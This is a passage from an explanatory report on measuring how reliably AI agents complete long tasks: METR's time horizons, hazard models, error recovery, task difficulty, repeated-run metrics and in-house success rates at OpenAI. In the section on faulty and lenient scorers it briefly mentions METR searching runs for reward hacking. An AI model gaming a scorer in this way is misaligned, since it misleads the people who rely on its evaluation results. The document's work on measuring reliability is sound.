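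Zhao also compared the two halves of the long runs. If the hazard doesn't rise, the chance of completing 48 steps should be at least the square of the chance of completing 24. Qwen3-8B's chance of completing 48 steps was 50 to 63 percentage points below that square. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and set the second half as a new task, the error rate returned to about the level of a short task.

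A rising hazard makes the success curve steep and the horizon ratios small, while METR's curves are shallow and seem to show a falling hazard. The two findings are compatible because METR's curve compares different tasks, and Zhao proves that we cannot infer from such a curve how the hazard changes within any one task. The step-by-step experiments show that accumulating errors can produce a sharp limit on a uniform task, but they do not explain why METR's 50 percent horizon is five times its 80 percent horizon.

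Human time is also an imperfect measure of how many steps an agent can fail on. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks, for 23,392 runs in all, and gave partial credit for completed subtasks. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Reading and merging more files takes a person much longer but apparently adds few new ways for an agent to fail.

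### Recovery from mistakes

In the running-total task, one wrong addition makes every later total wrong, so the product rule's assumption that errors are fatal holds unless the agent goes back and corrects the mistake. In most real work, errors are easier to recover from. For example, an agent can fix code that fails a test. If an agent makes an error on a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction ρ of those errors in time, the chance of a fatal error per step is e(1 − ρ), and under the product rule every horizon becomes about 1/(1 − ρ) times as long. Repairing half of all errors doubles the horizons, and repairing 90 percent makes them ten times as long, even if the agent makes errors just as often.

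Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often agents recover from their errors without help. They collected 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs, had two language models mark the errors, and checked every mark by hand. Agents recovered from 54.8 percent of 1,202 errors on the desktop and browser tasks, typically within two steps, but from 32.8 percent of 201 errors in a separate set of web tasks. On the desktop and browser tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6 percent of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9 percent. If every unrepaired error made the task fail and the hazard were constant, that improvement alone would make all horizons 1.6 times as long.

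Agents that recovered from none of their marked errors still completed 20.6 percent of their tasks, so an unrepaired error does not always cause failure. Agents that recovered from all of their marked errors completed only 60 percent. Those that recovered from some but not all completed 18 percent, no better than those that recovered from none, which is consistent with a single remaining error often being enough to make a task fail.

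Weak models recover from errors much less often. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 79 percent of runs on one test of multi-step tool use and 96 percent on another, and later corrected only 19 percent of its faulty steps. Errors were defined and marked differently in the two studies, so the gap between 19 and 66 percent is only a rough guide to how much recovery improves with ability.

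Some failed runs contain the information that the agent needed to recover. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace the origin of the failure in 95 unsuccessful runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief behind the failure before the run ended, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents recover from their errors.

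The decisive mistake in these runs came at a median of 18 percent of the way through. In 56 of the 95 runs, it lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated if restored to an earlier state. An agent that chooses its plan at the outset runs that risk once, whether the task takes one hour or ten. This would concentrate the hazard near the beginning, as Hamilton's values of κ suggest. But a failed run often continues long after the decisive mistake, so the mistake looks earlier than it was relative to the work the task required.

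## Tasks of the same length that differ in difficulty

Accumulating errors explain why success falls with task length, but on uniform tasks they produce a steeper success curve than METR's. The second cause of the gap between the 50 percent and higher-reliability horizons is that tasks taking people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI agent.

Because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, a 50 percent success rate at a given length can mean two things. The agent might have a 50 percent chance on every task, or it might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the others. If it solved a task yesterday, it would have a 50 percent chance of solving it again today in the first case and would be certain to in the second.

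METR's results lie between these extremes. For example, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its 50 percent horizon and never solved another third. If each run had been a coin flip, six runs would all have had the same outcome on only 3 percent of the tasks, and eight runs on less than 1 percent.

The same pattern appears across METR's whole dataset. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result for 83 percent of model-task pairs, while the fitted logistic curve predicts about 60 percent if runs are independent. Many of these pairs match a strong model with an easy task or a weak model with a hard one, so the runs would nearly always agree anyway. The difference between 60 and 83 percent therefore understates how much the outcome depends on the particular task when an agent is near its horizon.

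In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's success rates on the eight-hour RE-Bench problems ranged from zero to 100 percent. Difficulty also depends on the model. Opus 4.5 failed every run on two other public tasks, one of them in symbolic regression (finding a formula that fits a set of data). Its successor, Opus 4.6, solved the symbolic regression task in 83 percent of runs but failed every run of the other.

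### How easy and hard tasks flatten the curve

Suppose that half of the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The hazard is constant on both kinds, as in Ord's first model, but the agent's half-life is 30 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones. For a task picked at random, the chance of success is the average of the two, with t in hours:

S(t) = ½ · 2^(−t/30) + ½ · 2^(−t)

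The last column of the table shows an agent with the same 50 percent horizon and one constant hazard for all tasks.

| Human time | Easy task | Hard task | Random task | One hazard for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 99.6% | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| 42 min | 98% | 62% | 80% | 88% |
| 3 h 38 min | 92% | 8% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 h | 79% | 0.1% | 40% | 15% |
| 30 h | 50% | almost 0% | 25% | 0.3% |

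Mixing the two kinds of task lowers success on short tasks and raises it on long ones. For the mixture, the 50 percent horizon is 5.2 times as long as the 80 percent horizon, which happens to match METR's estimate for all models together. For easy tasks alone or hard tasks alone, the ratio is 3.1. The mixture's 99 percent horizon is about 100 seconds, so its 50 percent horizon is about 130 times as long, compared with 69 times for either kind of task alone.

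On tasks that take 3 hours 38 minutes, the agent's average success rate is 50 percent, but it nearly always solves the easy ones and nearly always fails the hard ones, so the average curve does not describe any single task. If the agent attempted each task of that length six times, all six attempts would have the same result on 60 percent of the tasks, close to the two thirds that METR found for GPT-5.

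The mixture also makes the hazard seem to fall as tasks get longer. On very short tasks, the overall hazard is an average over both kinds. On tasks of ten hours or more, the agent fails almost all the hard ones, so any further decline in success comes from the easy ones and happens at their lower rate. The apparent hazard drops about fifteenfold, although the hazard within each task is constant. Zhao points out that demographers have known about this problem for decades. The frailest members of a population tend to die first, so the death rate among the survivors can fall even if no individual's risk does.

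In this example, nearly all the failures at the 99 percent horizon come from hard tasks. If someone could recognize the easy tasks in advance and gave the agent only those, its 99 percent horizon would be 26 minutes instead of 100 seconds. The agent's confidence may not help much in identifying the easy tasks. Princeton HAL, a project that tracks how reliable agents are, reports that recent models' confidence matches their average accuracy better than before, but has not become better at distinguishing the tasks they will solve from those they will fail.

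### Measuring consistency with repeated runs

Repeated runs of the same task show how much of an agent's failure rate comes from chance and how much from hard tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two measures for this. The first, pass^k, is the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed. The second, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of them does. If an agent succeeds in c of its m runs on a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

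pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. If an agent succeeds in four of six runs, both runs succeed in 6 of the 15 possible pairs, so its pass^2 on that task is 40 percent. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

An agent with a single-run success rate of 50 percent would have a pass^4 of 6 percent if every task were a coin flip, and 50 percent if it always solved half of the tasks and never solved the rest. If its tasks split into thirds like GPT-5's, with one third always solved, one third never solved and one third with mixed results, its pass^4 would be about 35 percent, assuming that the mixed tasks are coin flips.

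Results on other benchmarks also depend on both chance and difficulty. *MultiVerse* (2026) tested agents on tasks that require software tools, with three runs for each combination of model, scaffold and task. The average success rate was 49.2 percent. All three runs succeeded in 32.9 percent of cases and at least one succeeded in 65.6 percent, so about a third of cases always succeeded, a third sometimes did and a third never did, almost the same split as GPT-5's. If every run had independently had a 49.2 percent chance of success, the figures would have been about 12 and 87 percent. But these averages combine several models, so part of the agreement between runs comes from strong models that usually succeed and weak ones that usually fail.

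*MultiVerse* also compared pairs of runs by the same model on the same task. Repeating a run with the same scaffold changed the result about 21 percent of the time, and switching to a different scaffold changed it about 25 percent of the time, so most of the disagreement between scaffolds was ordinary variation between runs.

Chance had a larger role in *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on operations research, the use of mathematics to plan things like schedules and deliveries. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each of 107 tasks three times. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 every time. On the 34 hardest tasks, it solved 11 at least once and one every time. In *MultiVerse*, half of the cases with at least one successful run had success in every run. The balance between chance and difficulty evidently differs between kinds of work, so the balance in METR's software tasks may not hold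 elsewhere.

Alfredo Merlet Echavarría applied pass^k to time horizons in an October 2026 preprint, which Zhao summarizes. Merlet Echavarría fitted a curve for pass^4 to METR's runs and found the task length at which an agent has a 50 percent chance of succeeding four times in a row. On average, the ordinary 50 percent horizon was 2.33 times as long as this four-run horizon on METR's original suite and 2.39 times as long on the larger one. An agent with an ordinary horizon of ten hours would therefore have a four-run horizon of a little over four hours.

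This is a much smaller drop than it would be if all tasks of the same length were equally hard. In that case, an agent would need a success rate of 84 percent on each run to succeed four times in a row half the time. With METR's shared ratio of 5.2 at 80 percent, the logistic curve reaches 84 percent at about a seventh of the 50 percent horizon. If the agent instead solved each task either always or never, the horizon for four successes in a row would equal the 50 percent horizon. The ratio of about 2.4 is closer to 1 than to 7. A large part of the gap between METR's 50 and 80 percent horizons therefore comes from differences between tasks, and an agent that has succeeded once at a task is much more likely than average to succeed at it again. For the same reason, trying again after a failure helps less than it would if runs were independent.

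### Whether the hazard falls within a task

The two-type example shows that a mixture of constant hazards can look like a falling one. Zhao proved a more general result. In Zhao's model, every task has an unobserved multiplier Z, which makes it harder or easier for the agent than other tasks of the same length. The chance of success on a task with human time t is

p = exp(−Z · (t/s)^k)

where s reflects the agent's ability and k is the shape of the hazard within a task. As with κ in the Weibull curve, a value above 1 means a rising hazard and a value below 1 a falling one. (This k has nothing to do with the number of runs in pass^k.)

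Suppose the success curve for random tasks is logistic with slope β. Zhao showed that any k of at least β can produce exactly this curve, given the right distribution of Z. METR's shared ratio of 5.2 corresponds to a slope of about 0.84, so the hazard within each task could be falling slightly, constant or rising steeply, and the curve would be the same. More data of the same kind would not show which of these is true.

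The same limit applies to the Weibull fits that convinced Ord the hazard falls. A fitted shape of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard and the tasks differed only in difficulty, yet the Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53. Ord had mentioned in a footnote to his 2025 paper that an average of exponential curves with different rates would make the hazard appear to decline.

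Repeated runs can help separate the possibilities. If one run succeeds with probability p, two independent runs both succeed with probability p². Squaring p doubles the exponent in the formula, and so does multiplying t by 2^(1/k). The success rate for pairs of runs at one task length therefore equals the success rate for single runs on tasks 2^(1/k) times as long. In general, the 50 percent horizon for n successes in a row is the ordinary 50 percent horizon divided by n^(1/k).

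| Hazard within a task | k | Two-run horizon | Four-run horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.84 | 2.3 times shorter | 5.2 times shorter |
| Constant | 1 | 2 times shorter | 4 times shorter |
| Rising | 2 | 1.4 times shorter | 2 times shorter |

All three rows have the same single-run curve, which uses METR's shared ratio. Merlet Echavarría's ratios of 2.33 and 2.39 correspond to a k of about 1.6, which would mean a rising hazard.

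Zhao used METR's published runs to estimate k separately for each model, focusing on models with a 50 percent horizon of at least 100 minutes. The median 1/k was 0.39 (k of about 2.6) for the five such models on the original suite and 0.52 (k of about 1.9) for the ten on the larger suite. The 95 percent intervals excluded a constant or falling hazard for all five models on the original suite and for nine of the ten on the larger one. Zhao also describes an anonymous paper, under review at the time, that independently used repeated runs to correct the Weibull fits and found values of k above 1.

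These estimates assume, among other things, that runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is accounted for. If METR starts several runs together and they share a faulty server, they may fail together, which would look like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches. The result held for all five models on the original suite, but for only three of the five models with enough data on the larger one.

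The human completion times are another weak point. When Zhao included only tasks on which METR had timed people, three of the five intervals on the original suite still excluded a constant hazard, but none of the ten on the larger suite did. Zhao also had to assume that, apart from the effect of length itself, long tasks vary no more in difficulty than short ones.

The most important assumption, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption, is that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard for the agent as a complete one-hour task. We need it to interpret k as the shape of the hazard within a task. We cannot confirm it from METR's data, because METR records only whether an agent completed each task, and each task has just one length. If success declines with length, a model that satisfies the assumption can generally reproduce the data, whether or not the assumption is true.

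Zhao tested this assumption with the paired experiments on chains of sums, and the assumption did not hold. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B did worse on the shared steps in the longer version for 65 of 100 problems, better for 17 and equally well for 18. In a later experiment, the error rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8 percent when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4 percent when it continued to step 48. With gpt-oss-20b, the share of runs that got the first 48 steps right was 31.5 percentage points lower when the problem had 96 steps.

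A value of k above 1 could therefore mean that agents become more likely to fail as they get further into a task, or that longer tasks are harder from the start, for instance because they come with more material to read. The experiments show that the second explanation is realistic, but not how much it matters for METR's tasks, since they covered only two open models and one kind of artificial problem, with no tools. Zhao suggests that benchmarks record whether an agent is still on track at fixed points during a task, and give it the same problem at two lengths.

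Whichever explanation is right, Zhao's model implies that among equally difficult tasks, success falls steeply as length increases. With k at 1.9, the 50 percent horizon for such tasks is 1.8 times the 80 percent horizon and about nine times the 99 percent horizon. For tasks drawn at random, the logistic curve gives ratios of 5.2 and about 240. If the model is right, most of the gap between the 50 and 99 percent horizons comes from not knowing in advance which tasks are hard. The ninefold figure is only a rough indication, because it extends the model well beyond the success rates that can be checked against the data.

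### Typical tasks and random tasks

The variation in difficulty has also led to a dispute about what METR's 80 percent horizon means. Jonas Moss raised it in a post on LessWrong, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). Moss reanalyzed METR's data with a model in which the difficulty of a task depends on its human time plus a random amount of its own. With such a model, there are two ways to define an 80 percent horizon:

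- The *typical* horizon is the length at which the agent has an 80 percent chance on a task of average difficulty for its length.
- The *marginal* horizon is the length at which it has an 80 percent chance on a task picked at random.

If an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of average difficulty, its average success rate across tasks of the same length is also 50 percent, because the harder and easier tasks cancel out. They don't cancel out when its chance on the average task is 80 percent, because it can gain at most 20 percentage points on an easier task but lose up to 80 on a harder one.

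Suppose that, on tasks of average difficulty, an agent's 50 percent horizon is twice its 80 percent horizon and ten times its 99 percent horizon. Suppose also that a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard for the agent as an average task five times as long. On tasks drawn at random, the 50 percent horizon is then about 4.7 times the 80 percent horizon and about 75 times the 99 percent horizon. The hardest tasks shorten the horizon more when the agent has to be more reliable.

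Moss believed that METR was calculating the typical horizon, and concluded that its 80 percent figures overstated what models can do about tenfold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, while Moss's model gave 21 minutes for a typical task and 48 seconds for a random one. For the best models at the time, Moss estimated a marginal horizon, meaning the horizon for a random task, of about six minutes. Moss admitted that this sounded short, but argued that models often need several attempts to get the details of a request right.

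Thomas Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so the results near one hour include both easy and unusually hard one-hour tasks. METR never calculates an average difficulty for each length, which it would need for a typical horizon. Kwa expected a better analysis to raise METR's 80 percent horizons, because errors in the human times make the curve too flat.

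Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR and wrote its note on modelling assumptions, agreed with Kwa. A model that estimates the spread in difficulty separately has to average over it to predict success on a random task. METR's simpler curve has no separate term for the spread, so the spread makes the fitted slope shallower. Barry had built a similar model that also used the marginal definition. Its 80 percent horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's, although mostly within the margin of error.

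Barry thought the disagreement with Moss came from tasks whose lengths METR had estimated rather than measured by timing people. If an estimate is wrong, the task looks unusually easy or hard for its length. Moss's model treated all such differences as real differences in difficulty. Barry estimated the spread of these differences separately for timed and untimed tasks, and used only the timed ones to calculate horizons.

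Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's horizons typical, but doubted that they were marginal either, since METR does not explicitly average over difficulty. Moss said that a proper estimate would need METR's individual human times, which were not public. With the available data, Moss added, 80 percent horizons depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The uncertainty in the human times may matter less for the 50 percent horizon. When ErnestScribbler included it, the error bars widened by only 14 percent.

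Kwa and Barry are right about the main point. The 80 percent horizon for a random task is the length at which agents succeed in 80 percent of their runs, averaged over all tasks of about that length. We can estimate it without any model of difficulty. METR did this for Claude Opus 4.6 in its note, using a local regression, which estimates the success rate at each length from the tasks closest to it. Before any correction for errors in the human times, the results imply an 80 percent horizon of about 67 minutes, compared with about 70 for the logistic curve. If METR's figure were ten times too long, the local regression would have given about seven minutes. The method smooths over a wide range of lengths, so it could miss a moderate error, but probably not a tenfold one.

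Nguyen and Fithian also define the time horizon in terms of a random task. Their main statistical model gives each task its own difficulty and averages over the spread of difficulties, as Moss recommended. It also allows the results of an AI model's runs on the same task to be more alike than the task's difficulty would predict, since a task can suit one AI model better than another. The statistical model predicted held-out results better than the logistic curve on all 12 of their measures, including those that tested the 80 percent horizon directly.

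The marginal horizon is more useful to anyone who gives an agent tasks without knowing how hard each one will be. But it describes a random task from METR's suite. Other tasks with the same human times may vary more in difficulty, which would shorten the 80 percent horizon even if the 50 percent horizon stayed the same.

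## Why a 99 percent horizon has not been measured

Every 99 percent horizon given so far is an extrapolation. METR publishes horizons only at 50 and 80 percent, and any higher figure comes from extending the fitted curve to success rates that cannot be checked with METR's tasks. In his January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that horizons at 99 percent and above cannot be fitted without much larger and better benchmarks.

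### How many tasks it would take

Suppose an agent fails a fraction p of all tasks of a certain length. If we pick n of these tasks at random, the chance that it passes every one is (1 − p)^n. A perfect score is good evidence against any failure rate that would make such a score unlikely, say less than 5 percent likely. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect score therefore satisfies

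(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 tasks the limit is 1 percent. An agent that passes all 300 has shown, with 95 percent confidence, that it succeeds at least 99 percent of the time on tasks of that length, and nothing stronger. Kwa's estimate is the same size: about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths.

Even 300 attempts is close to the minimum. An agent with a true success rate of 99 percent will fail three of the 300 on average, and has only a 5 percent chance of failing none. If it fails three, the 95 percent interval for its failure rate runs from 0.2 to 2.9 percent. An agent with a true success rate of 98 percent has about a 15 percent chance of failing three or fewer.

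To locate a 99 percent horizon, METR would need at least 600 tasks, with 300 at a length where the agent's success rate is above 99 percent and 300 at a length where it is below. METR's early 2026 suite had 228 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours. Even if all 228 were the same length and an agent passed every one, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be 1.3 percent.

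Repeating the same tasks is no substitute for adding new ones, because an agent's runs on one task usually end the same way. Suppose an agent always fails one task in 100 and always completes the rest. A set of 30 tasks has a 74 percent chance of including none that it fails, and ten runs of each would then produce 300 successes and a misleading perfect score. Using 300 different tasks would lead to the same problem if they were all variations on a few themes. Kwa warns that a benchmark without enough diversity and realism could miss the type of task that the AI fails in actual use.

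### Faulty tasks and unreliable scores

If 2 percent of tasks at every length have a broken scorer or an impossible instruction, even a perfect agent can pass only 98 percent of tasks. Measured success would never reach 99 percent, so, as Kwa points out, every model's 99 percent horizon would come out as zero. With the slope that METR's models share, the same faults would make the 80 percent horizon only about 12 percent too short and the 50 percent horizon about 5 percent too short.

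Kwa therefore wants far fewer than 1 percent of tasks to be faulty. That is hard to achieve when people write the tasks by hand. A single wrong answer key among METR's 66 one-step tasks would make 1.5 percent of them faulty.

Scorers can also be too lenient. If a scorer misses half of an agent's failures, an agent that succeeds 98 percent of the time appears to succeed 99 percent of the time, which more than doubles its apparent 99 percent horizon. METR uses language models, keywords and human reviewers to search for reward hacking, but at this level of reliability a few missed cases would change the result.

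Some runs are hard to classify as successes or failures. According to METR, the software that runs the tasks often breaks during an evaluation and has to be restarted. Zhao excluded runs with a fatal error from most analyses of METR's data but included them in one. An analyst measuring a 50 percent horizon can usually do either. For a 99 percent horizon, one crash in 100 runs, if counted as a failure, is all the failure allowed, so the analyst has to decide whether the agent caused it.

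### Tasks of a few minutes

Another reason METR gives for not reporting a 99 percent horizon is that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours may reach 99 percent only on tasks of about three minutes. A person given a three-minute task can spend much of that time reading the instructions and finding the right file, so small differences in how the task is presented change the human time by a large fraction.

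The shortest tasks in METR's suite are also its weakest part. Kwa concedes that the one-step tasks are lower in quality than some easy benchmarks outside software, such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This did not matter for their original purpose, placing early models like GPT-2 on the chart, because the long-run trend is the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

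Benchmark designers have little reason to fill this gap. Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark designers, mainly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in one or two years. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 are also of this kind. Such tasks help measure the 50 percent horizon of the strongest models, but they add no data on the shorter tasks that those models are almost certain to complete.

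### One curve for the whole range

Without direct measurements, a forecaster has to rely on the fitted curve. That curve has only two parameters, so the success rate it predicts for three-minute tasks depends partly on results from three-hour tasks.

A small group of long tasks can therefore distort the rest of the curve. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a LessWrong post, shash42 counted only 14 tasks in METR's original suite that take humans between one and four hours. Most frontier progress in 2025 took place in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on tasks of two to four hours pulled its fitted curve below the success rate it achieved on shorter tasks.

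Kwa would prefer a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, constrained so that success never rises as tasks get longer. METR kept the simpler curve partly because it is easier to understand and partly because the suite has too few tasks to support more parameters. Computing time was also a factor, since the analysis already involves about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for the error bars. Kwa recommends a spline to anyone who wants to measure high success rates and has a large enough benchmark.

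Alex Barry tried a spline and ten other alternatives in his March 20, 2026, note for METR. Some allowed more failures on easy tasks by using a different S-shaped curve or capping success at 99.5 percent. Others changed the fitting method so that a surprising failure counted less, or averaged the results of tasks of similar length instead of fitting a formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to these choices, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50 percent horizon and about two in the 80 percent horizon. Compared with METR's usual curve, these methods shortened recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and lengthened their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent.

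Barry thinks the selection of tasks matters even more than the curve, often changing horizons by a factor of two in either direction. The 80 percent horizon is also more sensitive to task selection than the 50 percent horizon. When he removed the public tasks, most models' 50 percent horizons changed by only 5 to 10 percent, while their 80 percent horizons generally changed more.

Barry's comparison of predictions on held-out tasks did not settle which curve to use. The shared-slope logistic did best, but the Weibull curve, the local regression and most of the other logistic versions followed with about equal results. Curves that perform equally well on METR's tasks can still give very different 99 percent horizons.

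### Five ways to reach 99 percent

The table assumes an agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours and an 80 percent horizon of two hours, and extends several curves through those two points. The normal curve, based on the bell-shaped distribution, is the traditional alternative to the logistic in item response theory. Barry's alternatives included the Weibull, the 99.5 percent cap and the Cauchy curve, which approaches 100 percent extremely slowly. The 98 percent cap represents an agent that fails one in 50 of even the shortest tasks.

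| Curve | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 52 min | 7 min | 98 s |
| Logistic | 47 min | 2.9 min | 12 s |
| Weibull | 41 min | 1.5 min | 3 s |
| Logistic, capped at 99.5% | 46 min | 1.4 min | none |
| Logistic, capped at 98% | 43 min | none | none |
| Cauchy | 16 min | practically none | practically none |

Apart from the Cauchy curve, the different curves give fairly similar horizons at 90 percent, but at 99 percent they range from seven minutes to no horizon at all. The Cauchy curve formally gives a 99 percent horizon of a few trillionths of a second. It is a poor candidate for the true shape because Barry does not list it among the curves that predicted held-out results well, but the capped curves are harder to dismiss.

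The normal, logistic and Weibull curves are almost impossible to tell apart on longer tasks. For a one-hour task, they predict success rates of 88.6, 87.9 and 87.2 percent. For a three-minute task, they predict 99.7, 99.0 and 98.4 percent. METR would need about 2,500 different three-minute tasks to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing the logistic prediction from the Weibull prediction at the 5 percent significance level.

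A cap on success is plausible because agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, as people do. Barry chose his 99.5 percent cap after looking at research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks between once in 200 attempts and once in 100. On that evidence, a skilled person might have a very short 99 percent horizon, or none. A genuine cap and one caused by faulty tasks would also produce the same success rates, so someone would have to examine the failed tasks one by one to tell them apart.

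### Horizons inside the flat stretch

All the curves in the table assume that success declines smoothly as tasks get longer, so they miss the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. In the simpler of their two models, a function f replaces the logarithm of human time:

logit S(t) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The function f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. It is a spline that can rise or stay level but never fall. Barry's splines did not beat the logistic curve on held-out tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because he fitted a separate spline to each model. With a shared spline, every model's results help determine the shape.

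Because f is nearly level between two and 30 minutes, raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new fit made the largest changes to the 50 percent horizons of models between two and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4 at about four minutes, and moved some of them outside METR's 95 percent intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, whose 50 percent horizons are far beyond the flat stretch.

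The 99 percent horizons of those strong models may now lie in the flat stretch. The logistic estimate is 2.9 minutes for the ten-hour agent and about 12 minutes for an agent with a 40-hour horizon and the same slope. If difficulty were completely level between two and 30 minutes, an agent that completed 98.9 percent of tasks in that range would have a 99 percent horizon of less than two minutes. If it improved to 99.1 percent, its horizon would jump to more than 30 minutes, at least 15 times as long. That improvement amounts to 0.6 fewer failures per 300 tasks, which a benchmark of the size Kwa describes could not detect.

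The spline does not solve the problem of extrapolation. It corrects the relation between human time and difficulty but keeps the logistic relation between difficulty and success, which determines how fast an agent's success rate approaches 100 percent as tasks get easier. Nguyen and Fithian tested their horizons directly at success rates around 50 and 80 percent. The better scores in those tests are good evidence for the flat stretch, but they do not show which curve is right at 99 percent.

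### What depends on the choice of curve

In an October 2026 preprint, Pranay Mahendrakar concluded from this disagreement that the trend in the 50 percent horizon hardly depends on which account of failure is right, but every forecast at high reliability does. Zhao cites the preprint for its argument that the constant-hazard, step-by-step and logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data.

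If the ten-hour agent's logistic curve became 10 percent steeper and its 50 percent horizon stayed the same, its 80 percent horizon would lengthen by 16 percent and its 99 percent horizon by 62 percent. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to those at 50 and 80 percent. That is reasonable if the curve keeps the same shape across generations of models, but a gradual change in slope too small to notice at 80 percent could have a large effect at 99 percent. Even a reliable growth rate would not be enough to determine whether the 99 percent horizon is seven minutes or one minute.

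Mahendrakar recommends that evaluators publish the distribution of success rates across tasks, based on repeated attempts, and build versions of realistic tasks that differ only in length. The distribution would show whether an agent's rare failures on short tasks are spread over all of them or concentrated on a few that it never solves. If they are concentrated, evaluators could check those tasks for faults, and users could try to avoid giving the agent similar work.

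## Success rates on real work

METR's success curves come from tasks designed for software to score. Most work is messier, so an agent's horizon on it could be much shorter, and the ratio between its 50 and 80 percent horizons could also differ. AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at the work of the companies' own staff, which gives some evidence on both points.

### OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's research

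The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18. OpenAI estimated how often agents finished the research tasks its staff gave them without a person intervening, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported these rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
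|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success falls with task length about as steeply as it does on METR's benchmark. If the shorter tasks typically take three hours and the longer ones six, then with the slope that METR's models share, 46 percent success on the shorter tasks would fall to 32 percent on the longer ones, and 23 percent would fall to 14 percent. OpenAI's actual figures for the longer tasks are 35 and 13 percent.

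On that slope, the 50 percent horizon inside OpenAI rose from about 43 minutes in March to two and a half hours in October, doubling every four months. Newsroom America gives the same pace for frontier models on METR's benchmark. The 80 percent horizon in October would be just under half an hour, but this estimate is much less certain. A curve drawn through OpenAI's two October figures, without METR's slope, gives 17 minutes. If the second figure were 32 percent instead of 35, the same method would give 30 minutes.

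The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. On METR's shared slope, a difference that large would require tasks 18 times as long. The coding tasks may also have been longer, which would explain part of the difference.

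An earlier OpenAI report from September, which has the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how OpenAI judged success. An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It estimated the human times rather than measuring them. Over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so some of these details may have changed.

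OpenAI also cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned not to delegate tasks the agents would fail, the success rate would rise without any change in the models. If better agents led them to delegate harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement.

Researchers at OpenAI have mixed opinions of the agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In interviews, they criticized the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", but in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. An agent that fails half of its three-hour tasks is evidently still valuable to people who can check its work and try again.

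### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that figures from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the benchmarks. Naam compared the companies' in-house 80 percent horizons with those that benchmark results would predict. The Google data come from the Gemini 4 Argon model card. Naam's ratios imply in-house horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

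To estimate benchmark horizons, Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into corresponding METR horizons. For each company's own models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models from any company on September 1, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 177 times as long as Google's. The ratios from the original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of rapid progress to superintelligence, were 111 and 114.

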